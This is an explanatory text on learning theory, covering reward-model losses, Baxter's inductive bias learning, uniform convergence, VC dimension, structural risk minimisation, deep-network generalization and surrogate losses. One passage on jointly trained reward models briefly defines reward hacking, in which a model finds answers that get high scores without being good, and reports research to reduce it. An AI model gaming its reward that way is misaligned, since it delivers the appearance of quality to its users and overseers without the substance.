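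Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same loss as 3 and 1, so training determines only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. As *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) points out, the scores can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt without changing the loss. A response that scores 3 may therefore be worse than one that scores 1 on another prompt.

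With squared loss, the same kind of network gives a number that has a meaning on its own. Annotators rate each response, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the loss is

(s − rating)²

The best output is the mean rating, so a score of 3 means that raters would give this response about 3 on average. *TPPO* (2026) also uses squared loss, but to judge half-finished solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The outcome is 1 if the finished solution is correct and 0 if not, so the output estimates the chance that the model will go on to succeed, as with the Brier score. That chance changes as the model improves, so the best function changes during training even though the loss and H stay the same.

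Strictly speaking, a new final layer gives a new H, because a function with one output isn't a function with 100,000 outputs. The rest of the network, which contains nearly all of the weights, carries over.

### What a change of loss does in practice

Comparing the losses fairly requires using the same network and the same texts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in several ways and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses.

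| Loss | Overall accuracy | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on helpfulness ratings | **93.0%** | **84.2%** | **94.6%** | 95.8% |
| Pairwise logistic loss | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | **97.9%** |
| Next-token log loss | 90.0% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

The version in the last row kept the language model's usual output and learned to write which response was better. Without any of this training, the same language model scored 84.0% as a judge, so all three losses improved it. The pairwise loss did best on mathematics and code, and squared loss did best on safety.

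Wang and colleagues also weighted the pairwise loss by how strongly people preferred a response, multiplying it by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This raised the network's overall accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Training the network first with squared loss on the ratings and then with this weighted loss raised it to 93.7%.

These experiments used the same texts but different outcomes. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Pairwise training left out the 22% of pairs that had no clear winner, although their ratings were still usable. Part of the difference between the losses may therefore come from the labels.

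Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, made a similar comparison with 40 smaller models, with 0.5 to 10 billion weights. Squared loss gave higher accuracy for 37 of them, often by a wide margin. Google's gemma-2-9b-it, for example, reached 88.1% with squared loss and 72.3% with pairwise loss. The comparison somewhat favoured squared loss, because the models trained with it made twice as many passes through the data and used some preference data to decide how to combine their ratings into one score. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks for stronger models, which would fit the small gap at 70 billion weights. Their figures support this only weakly, since several of the smallest models also have very small gaps.

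A network can also be trained on two losses at once. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two final layers on one shared network, trained one with pairwise loss and the other with squared loss on ratings, and minimised the sum. They wanted to reduce **reward hacking**, in which a model finds answers that get high scores without being good. In one test, a small language model wrote up to 405 answers to each question, the reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a larger reward model judged that answer. Jointly trained networks selected better answers than networks trained with pairwise loss alone. Combining the scores of two separately trained networks gave worse results in this test than using the pairwise network alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from sharing the network, and not just from combining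 two scores. Because the judge was also a reward model, the test doesn't directly show what people would prefer.

### Learning the hypothesis space from many tasks

In all these cases, someone had already chosen the network. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) asks how a learner could choose its own H when it faces many related tasks under the same loss. "Bias" here means the restriction that H places on the learner, which trades approximation error against estimation error.

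With only one task, choosing H and then a rule from it is the same as choosing a rule from all the candidate spaces combined, so the learner gains nothing by choosing H first. Baxter therefore assumes an **environment** of tasks. Each task has its own distribution P over inputs and outcomes, and another distribution Q determines which tasks the learner is likely to encounter. In one of Baxter's examples, the tasks are to tell "A" from all other handwritten characters, to tell "B" from all others, and so on. Straightening rotated characters would help with all of these tasks.

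The learner has a family of hypothesis spaces and a sample of n tasks with m examples each. For each space H in the family, it finds the smallest empirical loss that any rule in H reaches on each task, then averages these n minimum losses. It picks the H with the smallest average. This is ERM with tasks in place of examples and hypothesis spaces in place of rules.

Suppose a clinic can take 1,000 yes-or-no measurements from a blood sample and wants to diagnose several related diseases. One measurement is informative about all the diseases, but nobody knows which one. For each measurement, let H contain the same four rules as in the first section, so that the family has 1,000 hypothesis spaces.

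For a single disease, the clinic has to choose among up to 4,000 combinations of a measurement and a rule. For n diseases, it chooses the measurement once and then one of four rules for each disease, which gives 1,000 × 4ⁿ combinations. The number of examples that guarantees a good choice grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Divided among the n diseases, this logarithm is

ln 4 + (ln 1,000)/n = 1.39 + 6.91/n

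Every disease needs enough data to choose among its own four rules, but the diseases share the work of finding the measurement.

Baxter proves that the same pattern holds for features computed by neural networks. The number of examples per task that is enough grows in proportion to

a + b/n

where a is the number that would be needed if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible sets of features. As n grows, the requirement falls towards a. For networks with yes-or-no features, Baxter also proves a lower bound of the same form, so in that case no cleverer method could avoid it.

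The general theorem gives explicit numbers. For losses between 0 and 1, it says that

m ≥ 64/(nε²) × ln(4C/δ)

examples per task are enough, provided m is also at least 16/ε². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected loss over the n tasks is at most ε above the average empirical loss, whichever H and rules the learner picks. C is a measure of the size of the family, and in the clinic's case it is at most 1,000 × 4ⁿ. With 0-1 loss, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem gives:

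| Number of diseases | Records per disease that are enough | Records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| 100 | 9,600 | 960,000 |

The number of records needed per disease never falls below about 8,900, however many diseases the clinic adds. These are worst-case figures with generous constants, and a real clinic would need far fewer records. The total number of records still rises with each added disease, so the clinic gains from studying more diseases only if it also wants to diagnose them or already has their records.

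How much sharing helps depends on the family. If the clinic already knew the right measurement, b would be zero and extra diseases would bring no benefit. If the same rule were right for every disease, the clinic could pool all its records, and the number needed per disease would fall in proportion to 1/n. Baxter shows that this is the best possible case. In the worst case, adding tasks leaves the bound unchanged.

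### Tasks the learner has not seen

A good H should also make new tasks easier to learn, which Baxter calls learning to learn. Once the clinic knows the right measurement, it has to consider only four rules for a new disease. A similar bound then requires about 37,000 records instead of 81,000.

However, the clinic can be confident that the chosen H will suit new diseases only if it has studied enough diseases as well as enough patients. In the example above, Baxter's theorem requires about 307,000 diseases, which is more than the number of recognised diseases. So although the theorem proves that learning to learn is possible, it can't help the clinic plan a study. Experiments have needed far fewer tasks. In one that Baxter describes, a learner used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of how similar two images are. The same measure then worked for learning 2,600 other characters.

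The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks. If the best rules in H have an average loss of 0.02 across the environment, up to 10% of tasks could still have a best loss of 0.2 or more. Someone still has to choose the family of hypothesis spaces, but Baxter argues that this is often easier than choosing H directly, because it is enough to believe that some good set of features exists and let a network search for it.

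Reward models similarly apply a simple function to features learned in earlier training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* leaves a trained network for images and text unchanged and fits only a linear final layer, using pairs such as a web caption and an altered version of it. Baxter's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the old and new tasks come from the same environment and use the same loss, whereas these features come from a network trained for other purposes.

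### When H suits one loss but not another

Baxter judges a hypothesis space by the loss of its best rules, so the same space can rate well under one loss and poorly under another. Suppose the distribution consists of the five points from the start of this section, with each x equally likely. Some straight line gives a perfect rule for the question "is y above 2.5?". For predicting y under squared loss, the best line has an expected loss of 2.0, while the Bayes-optimal rule, which outputs the right y for each x, has a loss of zero. The approximation error of H is therefore 0 for the first task and 2.0 for the second.

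Squared loss can also hide the fact that a hypothesis space is too small. Suppose a bakery sells exactly 100 loaves on ordinary days. On market days, which are half of all days, it could sell either 50 or 150 with equal chances. Let H contain only constant rules, which ignore the kind of day. Under squared loss, this restriction does not increase the expected loss, because mean demand is 100 on both kinds of day. But if the bakery loses 1 for each unsold loaf and 9 for each loaf it is short, the best constant rule is to bake 150 loaves every day, with an expected loss of 50. Baking 100 on ordinary days and 150 on market days halves this to 25. The kind of day affects the spread of demand but not its mean, so a test with squared loss would not reveal the problem.

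Ahrabian and colleagues' results show that the choice of loss can greatly change which network looks best. Falcon3-10B-Instruct ranked third of the 40 models with squared loss but tied for 33rd with pairwise loss, where its accuracy of 57.7% was not far above guessing. Phi-3-small-8k-instruct rose from 30th with squared loss to second with pairwise loss. These rankings describe the functions that training found, and a network may be able to represent better ones. They still give developers a good reason to test candidate networks with the loss that the final model will use.

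## When does low loss on the training examples mean low loss on new ones?

If a rule is chosen before seeing the training examples, its empirical loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, because it is the average of n independent losses that each have the expected loss as their mean. But the empirical loss of the rule that ERM picks can be far below that rule's expected loss, as the clinic's records showed.

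Suppose we have 1,000 rules for predicting whether a share price will rise or fall on a given day. Their predictions are unrelated to each other and no better than a coin toss, so each rule has an expected 0-1 loss of 0.5. Over 20 days, any particular rule has about a 1 in 780 chance of making three or fewer errors. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules does this well is about 72%. In that case, ERM would pick a rule with an empirical loss of at most 0.15, and that rule would be wrong half the time from then on.

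### Why uniform convergence is enough

Uniform convergence solves this problem because it covers every rule that ERM might pick. Suppose the empirical loss of every rule in H is within ε of its expected loss. Let ĥ be the rule that ERM picks and h* the best rule in H. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(ĥ) + ε ≤ Rₙ(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle step holds because ERM picks the rule with the smallest empirical loss. The chosen rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best rule in H.

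Haussler's Lemma 1 extends this argument to learners that only come close to the smallest empirical loss. The chosen rule is at most ε worse than the best rule if three errors are each at most ε/3: the error in estimating the chosen rule's loss, the gap between its empirical loss and the minimum, and the error in estimating the best rule's loss.

The lemma doesn't provide a way to find a rule with near-minimal empirical loss. In *Agnostic PAC-Learning of Functions on Analog Neural Nets*, Maass gave a method for small networks with a fixed layout. It rewrites the network so that, once we choose which straight piece of its function each unit uses, the remaining weights enter the calculation only linearly. Each choice of pieces then gives a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the method keeps the best solution. For a fixed network, the running time grows polynomially with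 the number of examples, but it grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the method is impractical for large networks.

### One theorem for every task

Uniform convergence concerns only the losses of the rules. For each rule h we can define a function that gives its loss on every possible example:

l_h(x, y) = l(y, h(x))

The **loss class** is the set of these functions for all h in H. At the clinic, the rule "treat positives only" gives the function that is 1 for a healthy patient who tests positive, 10 for an ill patient who tests negative, and 0 for everyone else. The rule's empirical loss is the average of this function on the sample, and its expected loss is the function's mean under P.

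These functions are Vapnik's Q(z, α) in Haussler's notation, so one theorem again covers every task, provided we rescale the losses to the range it assumes. The size of the loss class also depends on which loss we choose. Under 0-1 loss, the lines x − 2.5 and 10x − 25 from the previous section are two functions in H but only one in the loss class.

### A finite number of rules

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed rule, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the empirical loss is off by more than ε:

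P(|Rₙ(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If H contains N rules, the probability that any of their empirical losses is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2N exp(−2nε²). We want this to be at most δ, and solving for n gives

n ≥ (1 / 2ε²) × [ln N + ln(2/δ)]

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 200 × (6.91 + 3.69), so 2,120 examples suffice. A single rule requires 738, and a million rules require 3,501. The number of rules has little effect because only its logarithm enters the formula. Changing ε has a larger effect, since halving it multiplies the number of examples by four. With 2,120 examples, the rule that ERM picks is at most 0.10 worse than the best rule in H. Reducing that gap to 0.05 takes 8,478 examples.

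These figures allow for the worst case, a loss that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Losses that are almost always 0 vary much less, so their average is more reliable. Haussler's relative distance uses this by dividing the difference between two losses by ν plus their sum. If ν = 0.05 and the distance between empirical and expected loss must be at most 1/2, then a rule with an empirical loss of zero and an expected loss of r must satisfy r / (0.05 + r) ≤ 1/2, so r is at most 0.05. With these values, Haussler's bound for a finite H requires 848 examples instead of 2,120.

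A direct argument for rules with zero training loss gives an even smaller bound. A rule with an expected loss above 0.05 has zero loss on at most 95% of examples, so the probability that it has zero loss on all n examples is at most 0.95ⁿ. With 1,000 rules, the probability that at least one such rule does so is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 at n = 194. All three calculations are correct, so a bound of 848 or 2,120 does not mean that a learner needs that many examples.

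### Infinitely many rules

There are infinitely many straight lines, so the formula for N rules gives no answer for them. But many lines have the same losses on a given sample. Suppose a line classifies a number x as "yes" when its value at x is positive. On five distinct numbers, lines can produce only 10 of the 32 possible patterns of answers, because the answer can change at most once from left to right. On n distinct numbers, they can produce 2n of the 2ⁿ patterns.

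Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this to replace the number of rules by the number of patterns. The proof in Haussler's paper has the same main steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples. If a rule's empirical loss on the first sample is far from its expected loss, its loss on the second is probably close to the expected loss, so the two samples disagree.
2. Whether they disagree depends only on the rule's losses on these 2n examples, and under 0-1 loss there are finitely many patterns of such losses.
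3. For each i, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the i-th examples of the two samples. All the examples come independently from P, so swapping does not change the probabilities. For any one pattern, a large disagreement after random swaps is very unlikely.
4. Add up this small probability over all the patterns.

The argument works if the number of patterns grows slowly enough. The **VC dimension**, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number d of inputs that the rules in H can classify in all 2ᵈ ways. For lines on a single number, it is 2. If d is finite, the number of patterns on n inputs is at most (en/d)ᵈ once n is at least d, where e is about 2.718, so it grows no faster than a power of n instead of doubling with each new input. No intermediate rate is possible, because if d is infinite, the rules can produce all 2ⁿ patterns on some n inputs for every n.

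Linear classifiers with k input variables have a VC dimension of k + 1, which is also their number of weights. In general, the two numbers differ. The rules "sin(wx) is positive" have one adjustable number, w, and an infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension can also be much smaller than the number of weights. Vapnik bounds the VC dimension of linear classifiers that must keep a minimum distance, or margin, between the dividing surface and the input points. If all the points lie within a distance of 1 from the origin and the margin is 0.2, the VC dimension is at most 26, even with a million input variables.

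For 0-1 loss, Vapnik turned these results into an interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of every rule in H exceeds its empirical loss by less than

√{ [d(ln(2n/d) + 1) − ln δ] / n }

For a linear classifier with ten inputs, d is 11. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the interval is about 0.098. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of these examples would therefore misclassify less than about 15% of new ones. If it misclassifies no training examples, Vapnik's sharper inequality for small losses reduces the interval to about 0.039.

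Uniform convergence is sufficient for ERM to work, and Vapnik's key theorem shows that a one-sided form of it is also necessary when losses are bounded. Here, ERM works if both the expected and the empirical loss of the rule it picks approach the lowest expected loss in H as n grows. This happens if and only if the largest value of R(h) − Rₙ(h) over all rules in H approaches zero. One-sided convergence is enough because ERM is misled by rules that look better than they are, while a bad rule that looks even worse does no harm. Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis over H. The theorem requires a stricter definition of success than the one given here, and that definition later turned out to matter.

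### Rules that output numbers

When rules predict prices or probabilities, almost every rule has its own pattern of losses. Haussler handled this with two tools that build on Pollard's work.

The **pseudo-dimension** extends the VC dimension to functions that output numbers. It is the largest number of inputs for which we can choose a threshold at each input so that functions in H produce every pattern of "above" and "at or below". For straight lines it is 2. Houses of 50, 100 and 150 square metres show why three inputs are too many. A line's value at 100 is the average of its values at 50 and 150. If the middle threshold is at or above the average of the other two, a line above the middle threshold must also be above at least one of the others. If the middle threshold is below that average, a line above both of the others must also be above the middle one.

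We need the pseudo-dimension of the loss class, which sometimes equals that of H. Haussler proved that the two are equal when, for every fixed outcome, the loss either always rises or always falls as the action increases. Logistic loss is an example, since a higher score for "ill" always lowers the loss if the patient is ill and always raises it if the patient is healthy. Squared loss on house prices doesn't qualify, because the loss falls as the prediction increases toward the price and rises once the prediction exceeds it.

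The second tool replaces an infinite class by a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. The **covering number** is the length of the shortest such list. For example, the predictions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 come within 0.1 of every constant prediction between 0 and 1. With k adjustable numbers of this kind, a list of 5ᵏ combinations is enough, and its logarithm grows only in proportion to k. In general, if the functions have values between 0 and 1 and pseudo-dimension d, the covering number at distance ε is at most

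2 × [(2e/ε) × ln(2e/ε)]ᵈ

whatever the distribution of the inputs. The proof then works as for a finite class, with a small allowance for the distance to the nearest function on the list.

A loss is **Lipschitz** if changing the action by some amount changes the loss by at most c times that amount, for a fixed c. For such a loss, a list that covers H to within ε/c also provides a list that covers the loss class to within ε. Absolute loss has c = 1. Squared loss has c = 2 when prices and predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the list must cover H to within ε/2. Log loss on a yes-or-no event has c = 100 if the forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, but it has no finite c without such a restriction.

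The function that turns a score into a class label isn't Lipschitz either, since a tiny change in the score can change the label from "no" to "yes". So for classification, we go back to counting patterns.

### How many examples the bounds require

Haussler applied his results to neural networks whose units each output 0 or 1. With the relative measure and the same settings as before, his formula gives about 7.5 million examples as enough to guarantee that a network with 100 such units, 1,000 weights and no training errors has an expected loss of at most 0.05. That is 7,500 examples per weight. The number is this large partly because the formula simplifies the algebra, and solving his original inequality numerically shows that about 2.2 million examples are enough.

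The more general bounds are even looser. For classification with ten inputs and a linear rule, Vapnik's interval shrinks to 0.05 at about 45,000 examples. Haussler's bound, which covers any losses between 0 and 1, requires about 3.9 million examples for the same accuracy with a class of pseudo-dimension 11.

Haussler warned that his bounds were too crude for choosing a sample size in practice. He gave them to show roughly how the required number of examples depends on features of the problem, such as the number of weights. He expected better practical results from cross-validation, which holds back some examples from training and tests the finished rule on them, but he called the method "only an engineering trick" because it measures overfitting without explaining it.

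The finite case explains why holding back examples for testing works so well. The trained rule is fixed before we test it, so we can use the bound for a single rule. With 10,000 test examples, the average loss is within 0.014 of the expected loss with 95% confidence, no matter how many weights the rule has. If a developer uses the same test examples to compare 1,000 trained networks and pick the best, the margin grows only to 0.023.

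### Choosing the size of the hypothesis space

When examples are scarce, Vapnik's interval is wide, so low training error guarantees little about error on new examples. He proposed **structural risk minimisation** for this case. The learner takes a series of hypothesis spaces, each containing the one before, and applies ERM in each. It then picks the space with the smallest sum of training error and interval.

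Suppose ten measurements are available, and the learner can use linear, quadratic or cubic rules. The training errors in the table are invented, and we assume they are the same for both sample sizes.

| Rules | VC dimension | Training error | Error bound with 10,000 examples | Error bound with 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 11 | 12% | **21.8%** | 15.5% |
| Quadratic | 66 | 5% | 26.1% | **12.7%** |
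| Cubic | 286 | 4% | 42.8% | 18.7% |

With 10,000 examples, the learner should use linear rules, even though quadratic ones make fewer than half as many training errors. With 100,000, it can use quadratic rules. Cubic rules fit slightly better than quadratic ones, but not by enough to justify their larger VC dimension.

Vapnik suggested building such a series for neural networks by adding units, allowing larger weights, or blurring the inputs less. Developers still limit the size of the weights with **weight decay**, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss.

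Vapnik reported results on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training examples and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM misread 5.1% of the test digits. A method that included a special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%, and smoothing the inputs gave 3.95%. The best result, 3.3%, came from a local version of the principle, which fits a separate rule to the neighbourhood of each new input. People misread about 2.5%. The drop from 5.1% to 3.3% is about 36 digits, but the difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is only three. The results support limiting the hypothesis space, though they don't test whether Vapnik's formula gives the right limit.

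Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues came closer to testing the formula in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*. They trained classifiers on 600 digits and tested them on another 600. The bound and the test error were lowest at the same weight decay, although the bound was so much higher that they had to rescale it to fit on the graph. Weight decay cut the test error of a linear classifier from 12.7% to 6.3%. Adding products of pairs of pixels and smoothing the images reduced it to 0.8%, or about five of the 600 test digits. Some of that improvement may be luck, because they report the best of several settings on the same test digits.

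The classifier with products of pixels had 66,049 weights but was trained on only 600 examples. Guyon and colleagues estimated its effective capacity at 196, using a formula that counts each direction in weight space only to the extent that the data, rather than the weight decay, determine the weights along it. They concluded that estimating capacity from the network's layout alone is far too pessimistic. But their estimate depends on the training inputs, while the VC dimension in Vapnik's theorem depends only on H, so the theorem does not directly justify using 196 in place of the VC dimension.

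### Learning without uniform convergence

For two-class classification, and for regression with absolute or squared loss, a problem is learnable for all distributions only if uniform convergence holds. According to *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), researchers believed this was true of learning problems in general, apart from trivial exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues disproved it for Vapnik's general setting in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010).

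In their example, the learner has to find the centre of a cloud of points when each record is missing some coordinates. The loss is the distance from the learner's guess to the point, counting only the coordinates that are present. Suppose all the points are at zero, and a fair coin decides whether each coordinate is present. The best guess is then zero, with a loss of zero.

With 20 records and more than 2²⁰ (about a million) coordinates, the chance that at least one coordinate is missing from every record is over 63%. A guess that is 1 in that coordinate and 0 in all the others then has an empirical loss of zero, but its expected loss is 1/2, because the coordinate will be present in half of all new records. The right guess also has an empirical loss of zero, so ERM could choose either. With infinitely many coordinates, the problem remains however many records the learner has. Shalev-Shwartz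 and colleagues also give a version with a small extra term in the loss, in which the guess with the smallest empirical loss is unique and always bad.

The problem is nevertheless learnable. The learner can minimise the empirical loss plus (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of the guess and λ is a positive number that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The penalty sets the never-observed coordinates to zero, because the empirical loss does not depend on them. It also makes the learner **stable**, which means that replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of the rule it returns. If no single example has much influence, the loss on an example in the sample must be close to the loss on a new one. This argument concerns only the rule the learner returns, so it holds even if other rules in H have misleading empirical losses.

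This does not contradict Vapnik's key theorem. Vapnik noticed that ERM can succeed without uniform convergence if one rule has a lower loss than all the others on every example, because ERM then always picks that rule. He excluded such cases by requiring the lowest training loss to converge to the lowest expected loss even after we remove all rules with an expected loss below any chosen level. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this requirement also excludes nontrivial problems. For example, when the loss includes a fixed penalty, ERM finds the centre of the cloud, although no rule has the lowest loss on every example and uniform convergence fails.

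### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks present a different difficulty in ordinary classification. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image-recognition networks trained on pictures with randomly assigned labels fitted those labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new pictures. The same networks, trained by the same method on the true labels, had low error on both the training pictures and new ones.

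With ten classes, a network that fits random labels perfectly has an empirical loss of 0 and an expected loss of 0.9. A bound that depends only on H and n, and holds for every distribution, must allow for this gap. The bound is the same when the labels are true, so it can't explain why the network then does well on new pictures. Weight decay and similar penalties don't explain it either, because networks without them also did well, though the penalties sometimes improved the results.

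One possible reply is that training reaches only a small, simple part of H, and that uniform convergence holds there. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the puzzle, points out that the experiments with random labels count against this. If training could reach only simple rules, it would have failed to fit the random labels.

This is consistent with the theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learning to classify. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) explains that the theorem is about learners that must succeed for every distribution. A particular training method can do well on one distribution, such as real photographs with their true labels, without succeeding for all of them.

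Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that older theory already accounts for these results. The relevant bound changes one step of the proof for a finite H. Instead of giving every rule an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, we choose weights P(h) before seeing the data, with a total of at most 1, and give each rule the share δP(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

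R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √{ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n }

for losses between 0 and 1. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes, equal weights of 1/N bring back the usual bound for N rules. With unequal weights, H can be infinite, and a rule with a large weight gets a tight bound however many other rules H contains. The weights are only a device for the proof, so the bound holds even if they have nothing to do with how the network was trained.

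Wilson gives more weight to rules with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. With 50,000 training pictures and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an expected error at most 0.24 above its training error. At 10,000 bytes the margin is 0.74. A network that fits 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to encode those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits, or 21,000 bytes. The margin is then above 1, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing. For the same H, the bound is therefore useful when the labels have a simple pattern but not when they are random.

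Real networks can compress well enough for this to work. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error rate of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten classes. This is a meaningful guarantee for a network with far more weights than training examples, though good networks make far fewer errors on the test pictures than the bound allows.

Simple models show the same behaviour as neural networks. Wilson fits polynomials of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. When the data lie on a simple curve, the fit is close to that curve, because higher powers are penalised more. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the higher powers and fits the noise perfectly. H contains very complicated functions in both cases, but the learner selects them only when simpler ones don't fit the data. Structural risk minimisation also favours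 simple rules, but by choosing a smaller H, whereas here H stays large.

This view also helps explain **double descent**, in which the error on new examples falls, rises, then falls again as a network gets larger. The second fall begins at about the size where the network can fit all the training examples. Beyond that size, many settings of the weights fit equally well, and according to Wilson the simpler ones take up a growing share of the possibilities. Wilson measures simplicity with the same kind of sum that Guyon and colleagues used for effective capacity. In both a neural network and a linear model, this sum rises until the model can fit all the examples, then falls.

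The bound applies to a network after training, so it doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network. Wilson mentions experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained in the usual way, which suggests that much of the preference for simple rules comes from the design of the network and not from the training method. Larger networks can even take up less memory after compression than smaller ones, and Wilson calls the reason an open question.

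## What if the loss that matters cannot be minimised directly?

ERM is often impractical with 0-1 loss, because finding the rule with the fewest training errors usually takes a computer too long. Learners therefore replace the **target loss**, the one that matters, with a **surrogate loss** that is easier to minimise. But the rule with the smallest surrogate loss may not be good under the target loss.

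### Why 0-1 loss is hard to minimise

Training usually changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a linear classifier misclassifies 30 of 1,000 examples. A tiny change in its weights moves the dividing line slightly, and unless the line passes over an example, the number of errors stays at 30. The empirical 0-1 loss is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the learner can't use its slope to choose the next step.

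Trying every division works only for small problems. A straight line can divide 1,000 points in a plane in about a million ways, which a computer can easily check. With ten measurements per example instead of two, there are about 5 × 10²³ ways. If some linear rule classifies every example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. Noisy data usually has no such rule, and finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) describe minimising empirical 0-1 loss as intractable for many classes of functions, not just linear ones.

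A convex surrogate avoids the problem for linear rules. If the loss is convex in the rule's output, and the output is linear in the weights, then the empirical loss is convex in the weights. It therefore has no local minimum that isn't global, so small downhill steps can't get stuck in one. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their output isn't linear in the weights, but a surrogate still provides a slope that can be used to train them.

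### Four surrogates

Let the two classes be y = +1 and y = −1. The rule outputs a score a = h(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The **margin** m = y × a is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. (Vapnik's margin in the previous section was a distance between the dividing surface and the input points.) The 0-1 loss is 1 if m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise.

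| Surrogate | Formula | Loss at m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into one, uses the exponential loss. The squared surrogate equals the ordinary squared loss (y − a)² because y is either 1 or −1. It penalises a score of 2 for a positive example as much as a score of 0, even though 2 has the correct sign. A truncated version sets the loss to 0 for margins above 1.

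### The best score at a single input

Let p be the probability that y = +1 for some input x. If φ(m) is the surrogate, a score of a has an expected loss of

pφ(a) + (1 − p)φ(−a)

Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best score for the logistic, exponential and squared losses. The best score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for logistic loss, half the log-odds for exponential loss, and 2p − 1, the mean of y, for squared loss.

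The expected hinge loss, by contrast, is a straight line in the score a between −1 and 1, where it equals 1 − (2p − 1)a. It rises as a moves beyond either end of this range, so the best score is 1 if p is above one half and −1 if p is below it.

| Surrogate | Best score at p = 0.51 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.04 | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 0.42 | 2.30 |
| Squared | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
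| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four give the right sign, but the hinge score doesn't show whether a case is nearly even or almost certain. At the clinic, the treatment threshold of 1 in 11 corresponds to a logistic score of −2.30. The best logistic score is −0.41 for patients who test positive and −2.94 for those who test negative, so the clinic can tell that it should treat only the first group. The best hinge score is −1 for both groups. To use the hinge loss, the clinic would have to build its costs into training by multiplying the loss on ill patients by 10, which would change the best hinge score for patients who test positive to 1. It would have to train again if its costs changed.

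### Which surrogates are consistent?

A surrogate is **consistent** if minimising it over all functions also minimises the target loss. Bartlett and colleagues express this as a condition on single inputs. For every p other than one half, restricting the score to the wrong sign must strictly increase the smallest expected surrogate loss. (They call such a surrogate "classification-calibrated", which has nothing to do with calibrated predictions.)

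They prove that a convex surrogate φ is consistent if and only if its slope at m = 0, φ′(0), exists and is negative. To see why this condition is sufficient, consider how the expected loss changes with the score a. At a = 0, its slope is (2p − 1)φ′(0). If p is above one half, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has lower expected loss than 0. By convexity, every negative score has higher expected loss than 0.

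All four surrogates pass. The hinge loss has a corner, but it lies at m = 1, where it does no harm. Bartlett and colleagues show that a corner at zero can cause a failure, using a loss that equals exp(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and exp(−m) for m > 0. This loss is convex and falls as the margin grows, but for every p between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly 0. An input with p = 0.6 then gets the same score as one with p = 0.4, although the right predictions are opposite.

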